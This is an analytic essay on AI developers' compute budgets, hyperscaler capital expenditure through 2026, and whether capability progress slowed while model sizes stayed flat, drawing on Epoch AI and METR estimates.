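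The same inputs can be used to estimate compute. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, and might reach 40% of that during training. At that rate, 185 million chip-hours come to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the usual guess of ten times GPT-4. The lower figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is probably much too low, because even the smallest cluster would need only 46 days to perform that much computation, about half of Epoch's shortest duration.

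GPT-5 used perhaps a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more, and this would hold even if both estimates were off by a factor of two.

### OpenAI's R&D compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Both figures rely on press reports of OpenAI's finances. For 2024, the reports gave $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was amortising the research cost, or spreading it over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which puts the full research cost at $2 billion. A four-year spread would raise the 2024 total to $7 billion, still less than the $9 billion projected for 2025.

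The 2024 numbers come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They seem about right, because OpenAI's reported inference bill of $1.8 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion implies a believable margin of about 50%.

OpenAI's audited accounts, as reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show that total R&D expenses, including salaries, rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $10.59 billion for R&D in 2025, which Zitron believes was mostly the cost of training models. That payment could also include experiments and synthetic data. If nearly all of it was for compute, the earlier projection of $9 billion was a little low.

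GPT-5's final run would have cost about $70 million at $2 per chip-hour and the same 40% efficiency. Reasoning training often uses chips less efficiently, so the true cost may have been twice that.

| OpenAI's spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of the flagship model | $390 million (GPT-4.5) | $70–140 million (GPT-5) |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $9–11 billion |
| Total compute bill | $7 billion | $17 billion |

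The last figure for 2025 counts only what OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D and for serving customers. The table lists GPT-4.5 under 2024 because OpenAI trained it that year, although it released the model in February 2025.

The final run therefore became several times cheaper, while R&D compute roughly doubled and the total bill more than doubled. Epoch infers that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. That seems likely, but annual budgets can't prove it, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and spent some of the 2025 money on later models and other products, such as video generation.

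### How much went into released models?

Epoch's study of 2024 also allows an estimate of the share of OpenAI's compute that went into the final runs of models it released. The study covers models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For every model except GPT-4.5, Epoch estimated the number of FLOP, then converted that into a cost.

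Some of Epoch's estimates of training compute have very wide ranges. The estimate is 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 for Sora Turbo, a video generator. For the early reasoning models, Epoch assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models. At $2 per chip-hour, training all of these models probably cost between $50 million and $100 million in total, much less than training GPT-4.5 alone.

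All the final runs together cost an estimated $450–500 million, roughly a tenth of R&D compute spending and 7% of the total compute bill. Even if every input were at the top of its range, their share of R&D compute spending would still be only about 30%.

A model's size therefore reflects little of the effort behind it. GPT-4o's final training run probably cost about $30 million. If OpenAI had made the model four times larger and trained it on the same text, the run would have cost about $90 million more, which is less than 2% of what the company spent on R&D compute that year. (Serving the larger model would have been a much bigger expense.) So GPT-4o's smaller size is weak evidence that OpenAI was putting less effort into development.

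The study doesn't cover unreleased models, so the other nine tenths of the spending could include large pretraining runs that failed. A billion dollars of failed runs would be real evidence of a stall, and would fit gw's suggestion that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining.

Companies spent at least some of the money on finding better methods. Josh You told Transformer that they put a lot of compute into experiments to learn which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before committing to a long, expensive run.

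Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for how experiments contribute, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is R&D compute. Researchers supply ideas and compute tests them, so each is less useful without the other. By this formula, increasing R&D compute from $5 billion to $9 billion speeds up software progress by about 30% without additional labour. That estimate uses dollars as a measure of compute and depends on exponents that nobody has measured well.

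Tadepalli mainly examines METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should also buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, anyone trying to predict or regulate the speed of progress should focus more on R&D compute than on the final training run.

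### The largest runs and the best models

The compute used in the largest final training runs has grown about fivefold a year. GPT-4, released in early 2023, used about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an Epoch AI estimate labeled high-precision. That is 21 times as much in 23 months, or 4.9 times a year.

Compute for the best-performing models grew much more slowly. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which is growth of at most 55% a year. If compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased 56-fold over the same period.

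The two trends reflect different companies' choices. The company that uses the most compute on one training run sets the record, even if its methods are mediocre. Epoch gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which passed the threefold mark without clearly beating its competitors. Transformer makes a similar point about Grok 4, which was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 even though xAI trained it on a very large amount of data. Andrew Lohn of CSET thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a good model. Companies with better methods could compete with less compute, and for a while they gained more by using it for post-training.

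They also had too few chips to do everything. You thinks it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half of its chips for three months on a GPT-5 that continued the old trend. He points out that a hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much compute each year. Spreading that increase over three years is more feasible, but still requires almost five times as much each year.

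Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may have slowed too. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have risen from Grok 3's level to 10^27 FLOP by about August 2025. According to You's forecast, no run would reach that size until 2027. If he was right, the record has grown by only about 50% a year since Grok 3, and compute for the final training run is one input that has nearly stalled.

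Data center size would not explain this slowdown. Lee (2025) calculates that the largest data center could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. At 20 a month, that is about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP over three months. Lee expected capacity at the largest site to more than double by the end of 2026. But a company would have to give up the site's other uses to train one model there.

Counts of large models are more encouraging. According to Epoch AI, Grok 3 was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the trend suggested there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic has probably trained few of them, since Sam McCandlish says that most of its 2026 models each used less than 10^26 FLOP.

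### The cost of a final run

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, close to Epoch's figure for Grok 4, and report projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for future runs. That range is reasonable for a run of 10^27 FLOP, which would cost about $1.4 billion on H100s at $2 an hour. At the same hourly price, $10 billion would buy a run of about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips should make both runs cheaper.

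However, the price of the most expensive run is a poor estimate of what it costs to train a leading model, which can be lower. At the same prices, 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million, so the final runs of most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost less than that. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays its own negotiated prices, so that figure is only a rough ceiling.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gave outsiders their first detailed view of its compute bill. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense and cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to figures that the research firm Sacra compiled from an amended filing.

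Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces the growth back to $433 million in 2023 and finds that OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year.

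Dollars are an imperfect measure of this growth. Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which is more expensive, so some of the increase in spending bought less computation than usual. In the long run, spending understates the growth in computation because chips become cheaper for the same performance.

Compute and infrastructure is a single expense that covers both R&D and serving customers. A chart for the R&D World article *Anthropic's R&D budget now rivals Eli Lilly's* separately puts total R&D spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. That total includes staff as well as compute, so it doesn't show how much of the compute spending went to R&D either.

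Anthropic spent at least $1.7 billion on compute for R&D in the half-year. It had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating expenses were $16.98 billion. R&D and compute add up to $18.69 billion, so at least $1.7 billion of compute for R&D must be counted in both totals. The true figure is probably much higher, since this minimum assumes that Anthropic spent nothing on sales or administration.

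Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.33 billion in Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Epoch also took figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published before listing their shares.

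| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

All four companies spent more on R&D compute than on inference. R&D's share of compute spending was highest at Z.ai, which had few paying customers to serve, and lowest at Anthropic, where revenue was growing fast. Anthropic's share may have fallen further in 2026. If it was still 60%, Anthropic spent about $11 billion on R&D compute in the first nine months of the year, and the final training run of a typical Claude model took only about 1% of that.

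Better numbers may come from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Several years of these figures would show whether final training runs are growing, without the need to estimate chip counts from satellite images.

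### Did GPT-6 use more compute than GPT-4.5?

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI would soon have many more chips.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, but no figure for its training compute has been published, so the forecast remains unresolved. The best indirect evidence is OpenAI's budget. If its R&D compute spending doubled again in 2026, to about $20 billion, matching GPT-4.5's compute at 2024 prices would cost about 2% of that, or $390 million, and less if chips have become cheaper. OpenAI spent about 8% of its R&D compute on GPT-4.5's final run and about 1% on GPT-5's. On these assumptions, GPT-6 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 if its final run received more than about 2%.

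The rapid fall in OpenAI's prediction error during 2026 is weaker evidence, because better data and algorithms probably account for most of it. Most of Anthropic's recent models needed less compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI was short of chips in September. Both are reasons for doubt, but Epoch's forecast still seems perhaps 75% likely to be right.

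## What does capital expenditure on data centres measure?

AI developers mostly train their models on chips owned by much larger companies, though Google and Meta are both developers and owners. When people say that investment in AI keeps growing, they usually mean the owners' capital expenditure. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is about 40 times what OpenAI spent on R&D compute that year.

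Their plans for 2026 are much larger, and grew during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what each company expected to spend in January and in October:

| Company | January forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
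| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025. That is also 84% of their total for 2024, which was about $250 billion. If they reach the top of their forecasts, their capex in 2026 will be 1.8 times what it was in 2025 and almost three times what it was in 2024.

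Analysts expect further growth in 2027. 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on a note from the investment bank Jefferies, gives the consensus forecast for the four companies as $1.04 trillion. That would be about 40% more than in 2026, with growth at half of 2026's rate. Alphabet also expects to spend more in 2027 (S&P Global, 2026).

Companies have promised to pay even more in future. According to Bloomberg's count, reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), the same four companies and Oracle have committed $1.3 trillion to leases that have not yet started and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year before, and Meta's is over $800 billion.

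### What the totals include and leave out

Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses and delivery equipment. Bloomberg's count of commitments includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but leaves out existing debt and leases that have already started, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary.

Much capital expenditure on data centres goes to things other than chips. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that about 60% of the company's 2025 investment went into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment. Some of the buildings should last 40 years or longer. A company can therefore build ahead of its needs, with high capital expenditure for a while but little added computing power, and fill the buildings with chips later.

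Capex also excludes some spending on AI computing. Alphabet has been short of chips, so it agreed to rent some from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year, according to CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026). Companies normally record this kind of rent as an operating expense. Google also sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and goods for sale count as inventory. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though the company did not explain the rise.

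Adding up the industry's spending can also overstate how much computing there is, because it can count the same chips twice. If Google buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, the purchase is part of Alphabet's capex and the rent is part of Anthropic's compute bill.

Prices and payment dates also affect the totals, and Ashkenazi warned investors about both. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A reader who saw only the lower forecast might have mistaken it for a sign of weaker demand.

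### From capital expenditure to model size

Alphabet has published enough to follow part of the path from spending to a trained model. Suppose it spends $100 on AI infrastructure:

| Step | Dollars left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All AI infrastructure | $100 | |
| Servers | $60 | Alphabet's own figure |
| Servers for Google's own use | just under $30 | Cloud customers get just over half of AI computing in 2026 |
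| Servers for developing models | $15 | assumes half of Google's own use |
| Final training runs | $1.50 | assumes a tenth of R&D, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024 |

The other $40 pays for the buildings, power equipment and networks that the chips need to run. The last two rows are guesses. The table also counts all servers as AI servers, though some are not. Some of the Cloud customers' half also goes into R&D, because Google rents chips to other AI developers.

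Even if the final runs took three times as large a share, they would use less than 5% of the money. Google could double or halve the compute for its next final run with little effect on Alphabet's capex. Between January and July, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex forecast by $20 billion, or about 11%. With changes that large, an outsider could not tell from capex whether one training run had grown or shrunk.

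Growth in capex does not translate directly into growth in model size either. Here is a simplified example for a developer that owns its chips:

| Step | Change from one year to the next |
|---|---|
| Spending | × 1.8 |
| Compute per dollar | × 1.4 |
| Compute bought | × 2.52 |
| Share of compute used for the final run | × 0.5 |
| Training compute | × 1.26 |
| Training tokens | × 1.26 |
| Active parameters | × 1.00 |

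By the 6ND rule, if training compute and tokens both grow by 26%, the model stays the same size. The developer has spent 80% more and its model is better trained but no larger, even though nothing has gone wrong with scaling.

With the same budget, other choices would produce models of very different sizes. If the developer kept the final run's share constant and divided the extra compute equally between parameters and tokens, the model would grow by 59%. If it cut the share to an eighth of its previous level, as OpenAI seems to have done between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, training compute would fall by more than two thirds. A sparse model's total parameter count could grow in any of these cases.

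#### Yearly spending and installed computing

The example compares a company's purchases in one year with those of the year before. But a developer can train on all the chips it has, including older ones, so one year's capex doesn't measure its installed computing, which builds up over several years.

The difference matters most when spending slows down. Take the four companies' totals of $250 billion, $410 billion and $740 billion for 2024 to 2026. Assume that a fixed share of each year's spending goes on chips, that compute per dollar rises 1.4-fold a year, and that the companies keep all their chips. If a billion dollars bought one unit of computing in 2024, they have about 2,270 units at the end of 2026. What happens next depends on capex in 2027:

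| Capex in 2027 | Units added | Growth in installed computing |
|---|---|---|
| $1.04 trillion (consensus) | 2,850 | 126% |
| $740 billion (no growth) | 2,030 | 89% |
| $370 billion (half of 2026) | 1,020 | 45% |

These growth rates are slightly too high, because the calculation ignores chips bought before 2024. Still, even if the companies halved their capex, which would look like a crash, they would end the year with about 45% more computing power than they started with. Developers could keep increasing their training compute for some time after investment had peaked.

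### Orders, deliveries and contracts

A company usually decides to build a data centre long before anyone trains a model in it. Epoch AI estimates that renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and a very large one or a large power plant takes two to three. It estimates four to five years for a new chip factory, which is needed if there aren't enough chips in the world. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to take four or five years.

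Suppose a company decides at the start of 2024 to build a data centre. It pays for land and buildings during 2024 and 2025, buys most of the chips late in 2025, and opens the site early in 2026. It trains a model there for a few months and releases it in autumn 2026, almost three years after deciding to build. Most of the spending appears in the 2025 accounts, but managers based the decision on what they knew in 2023.

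This delay partly explains why investment rose while model sizes stayed flat. The models of 2024 trained and ran on chips that companies had ordered in 2022 and 2023. Much of the capex of 2024 and 2025 was for later models and customers, so it should be compared with the models of 2026, whose total parameter counts do seem to have grown. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar point in February 2026 when an analyst asked how Google would close the gap between demand and capacity. He answered that this depended on "what we have done in the prior years" and that he expected to be short of supply all year.

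Contracts also make spending slow to respond to bad news. The $1.9 trillion of orders in Bloomberg's count is more than two years of capex at the 2026 rate, though some of it will pay for energy and other running costs. The leases add less to any single year's spending because some run for 30 years. Spread evenly over 20 years, the $1.3 trillion in leases would come to $65 billion a year. Alphabet's latest filing lists commitments extending beyond 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

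Capex would probably stay high through 2027 even if every manager at these companies lost faith in larger models tomorrow. The companies could cancel some orders, usually at a cost, and sublet some buildings. Chips, which make up more than half of Alphabet's spending, would be the easiest to cut because companies order them later than the buildings.

New commitments are better evidence of managers' current beliefs than capex is. Alphabet signed most of its trillion dollars of commitments within the past year, so its managers must have been confident very recently, though it is harder to tell what they were confident about.

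### What the spending is evidence of

Bengio and colleagues describe the data centre plans as a bet that computing power will remain important. This is broader than a bet on larger models, because the same chips can also run experiments or answer requests.

Answering requests takes a great deal of computing. Google's models processed over 10 billion tokens a minute for developers who pay for direct access in early 2026, up from 7 billion one quarter before. CBINEWS gives a figure of 22 billion for July. At that rate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. That is five times as much as xAI used to train Grok 3. (The real number is probably lower, since Google serves many requests with small models and can reuse its work on repeated prompts.)

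Google also cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, so the same money could pay for about 4.5 times as much use. This didn't reduce the need for new data centres, because demand from customers and Google's own teams grew even faster.

Capital expenditure on data centres could keep rising even if making models larger no longer improved them at all. If that had happened in 2025, companies would still have needed more chips to serve millions of customers who had only begun to use the existing models, and to run reasoning models that write thousands of tokens for each answer. They might even have needed more chips than if scaling had worked, because developers who can't improve a model by enlarging it have a stronger reason to let it reason for longer.

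Growing capital expenditure would be harder to explain if AI had stopped being useful. Epoch AI argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps. They might increase spending tenfold, release products, and see what these earn before deciding on the next increase. Overestimating the returns at a thousand times today's scale would be ruinous. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors work in steps, each new round of spending is some evidence that the previous one earned enough to justify another. But they check revenue, and a good product can earn revenue without using a larger model.

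Epoch AI also mentions an economic model, GATE, in which the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion, though Epoch calls this result dubious. The four companies are spending about 3% of that, so they are not acting as if they were certain that scaling will transform the economy.

How a company uses scarce chips is better evidence of what it expects from a bigger model than how many chips it buys. Google has more paying customers than it can serve, so any chip it uses to train a model costs it revenue. StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, an investor site's summary of Alphabet's July earnings call, reports that frontier model development has priority for Google's TPUs over Search, YouTube and Cloud. According to CBINEWS, Pichai told investors on the same call that Google was putting a lot of computing power into Gemini 4, then in training. If both accounts are right,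 Google was renting chips from SpaceX at high prices while it kept its own for a bigger model. A company that expected little from that model would have rented the chips to its customers instead.

Google is only one company, and it could be wrong about its own model or acting out of fear of falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. But it gave up something to train Gemini 4, so its choice is more informative than another $20 billion of capital expenditure.

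### Can the companies keep paying?

Those who think the spending can last point to customers who are already paying. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). In the third quarter it grew by 103%, to $30.7 billion, and the unit's operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026).

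Google Cloud also has a large backlog of contracts that customers have signed and it has yet to fulfil. The value of these contracts rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $514 billion by July, and they would take more than four years to fulfil at the rate of its third-quarter revenue. This demand gives Google good reason to build data centres, regardless of its view of scaling laws.

Free cash flow is the money a business generates minus its capital expenditure. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet generated $42.3 billion in the third quarter and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. That left its free cash flow at −$9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and it did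 not buy back any shares.

Alphabet's bad quarter was partly due to timing. For example, the company put money into inventory and paid more tax. Its free cash flow over the past twelve months was still positive, at $19.7 billion. But the next quarter is likely to be worse, because Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion by the end of December to meet its capital expenditure forecast for the year. If the business generates as much cash as it did in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow for the quarter will be between about −$11 billion and −$21 billion.

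Profits don't show the full cost yet, because a company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, as a charge called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, a sixth of its capex. If servers last six years and everything else lasts 20 years on average, each quarter of spending at the current level adds about $1.5 billion to the depreciation in every later quarter. After two years at this level, that would reduce quarterly operating income by about $12 billion, before allowing for old equipment that is fully depreciated by then. Quarterly operating income is now $40.6 billion, and Alphabet could bear the reduction if Cloud keeps growing.

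Like Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are short of cash. Meta's free cash flow has also turned negative, Stanciuc reports, and Oracle does not expect its own to be positive again until 2028. The older businesses that pay for the data centres are growing more slowly. Amazon's advertising revenue rose by 11% in the third quarter, its slowest growth since the company began publishing the figure in 2022.

Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value after publishing its results, according to InternetUA. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a wider fall in technology shares to fears about AI spending. Jefferies found that lenders were charging companies more and that the cost of insuring against their default had risen. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. That would make the consensus forecast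 of $1.04 trillion much too high.

The customers may be the weakest point, because some of the largest at Google, Microsoft and Oracle are AI companies that themselves depend on investors. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly where it was two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stagnated and says revenue is growing rapidly.

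Two flat months are weak evidence of a trend, especially since OpenAI had to turn away subscribers in September because it was short of compute. If the flat period lasted a year, though, OpenAI would struggle to pay for the capacity it has ordered, and part of the cloud companies' backlog would be worth less than it appears. Anthropic is in a better position. It had a small operating loss in the first half of 2026 and has since completed a successful share sale.

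The spending looks fairly safe for 2027, since orders have been placed, capacity is short and the largest buyers can still borrow. After that, it depends on whether AI companies' revenue catches up with what they have promised to pay, which better models would help with, though cheaper ones might help as much.

### The fibre-optic boom

Companies have spent on this scale before because of a belief that turned out to be false. In the five years after 1996, American telecommunications companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable and other equipment. A popular justification was that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The claim came from the telecoms company WorldCom, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report.

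In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, checked the claim. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but normally only doubled every year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold. If traffic grew at the slower rate, a company that built for the faster one would have about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years.

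By 2002, less than 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with over $100 billion in assets, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Most investors had taken the claim about traffic from the same source, so the size of the investment showed how widely people believed the claim but was not evidence that it was true.

Traffic kept growing quickly through the crash, and at one doubling a year it would have filled that excess capacity in about eight more years. So a collapse in capex would not prove that larger models had stopped improving, any more than record capex proves that they still improve.

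Unlike the cables laid in the fibre boom, most of which were unused, today's AI data centres are full and have customers waiting. But demand can look stronger than it is when sellers help to pay for it. In the 1990s, equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers the money to buy their products, and those loans went bad when the customers failed. Oracle now plans to use supplier financing and advance payments from customers to reduce what it pays upfront for projects, according to IT之家.

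AI companies also have less time to be proved right. Fibre can work for decades, so whoever bought it cheaply after the crash could wait for traffic to grow. Chips lose their value much faster. If compute per dollar keeps rising 1.4-fold a year, new chips will offer about 15 times as much compute per dollar after eight years. An investor who was right about AI but eight years early would still have useful buildings and power connections, but there would be hardly any demand for the chips inside.

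## Did capabilities slow down while model size was flat?

If developers stopped enlarging their models because AI had hit a limit, progress should have slowed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the return of larger models two or three years later. A single test is a poor measure of progress over such a long period, because leading models soon get nearly full marks on easy tests and older models score almost nothing on hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon avoid this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale.

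### How Epoch AI builds its index

The index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have taken only some of them, so a plain average would favour models that took the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model's expected score is:

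score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Epoch chooses the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a) that best fit all the scores it has. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Once models approach 100% on a benchmark, harder benchmarks are used to measure further progress. Epoch can put them on the same scale because some models have taken both the easier and the harder benchmarks.

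Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Developers can inflate a model's score by training it for popular benchmarks.

### The frontier during the pause

Epoch AI took the highest score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

| | Central estimate | 90% range |
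|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Progress almost doubled in speed midway through the pause. This change in speed is fairly robust, since two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of Epoch's resampled datasets, depending on the criterion.

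Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The record for other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the same period as the shorter estimate of the pause in size. The acceleration came from reasoning models, while other models may have slowed a little, since 6 points a year is at the bottom of the range for the years before the break.

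The first year of the pause looks like a stall. GPT-4 scored 126.2, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4's 90% range is 121 to 130, so these scores may hide some progress. The record then rose by 16 points in under ten months, to o1's 142.7. Flagship models had not yet shrunk by February 2024, and they were smallest during the months of fast progress that followed.

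The April break comes five months before the first reasoning models, but it is only weak evidence that something else started the acceleration. Epoch's two fitted lines have to join, so if scores jump in September, the line can only reach the new level by starting to climb earlier.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the highest score in the September data, at 162.5 points (90% range 159 to 166). That score is almost exactly on the line for reasoning models.

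### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which its fitted chance of success is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always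 failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated it with 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9), 121 minutes for o3 (74 to 201) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). These intervals are wide, but the 90-fold growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 is much larger than the uncertainty. The horizon doubled every 131 days (107 to 161) from 2023 onwards, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards.

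Epoch AI also looked for a break in METR's original data and found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. That is less than the speed-up in the ECI, though recent growth is faster when measured on METR's newer tasks than on the ones Epoch used. The two measures otherwise agree well. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the ECI's growth was equivalent to a doubling every 7 months before its break and every 4 months afterwards.

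The real acceleration was probably larger than 40%, because doubling the time horizon is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Epoch found that growth sped up in October 2024, just as the best model's horizon reached 30 minutes and each further doubling became harder.

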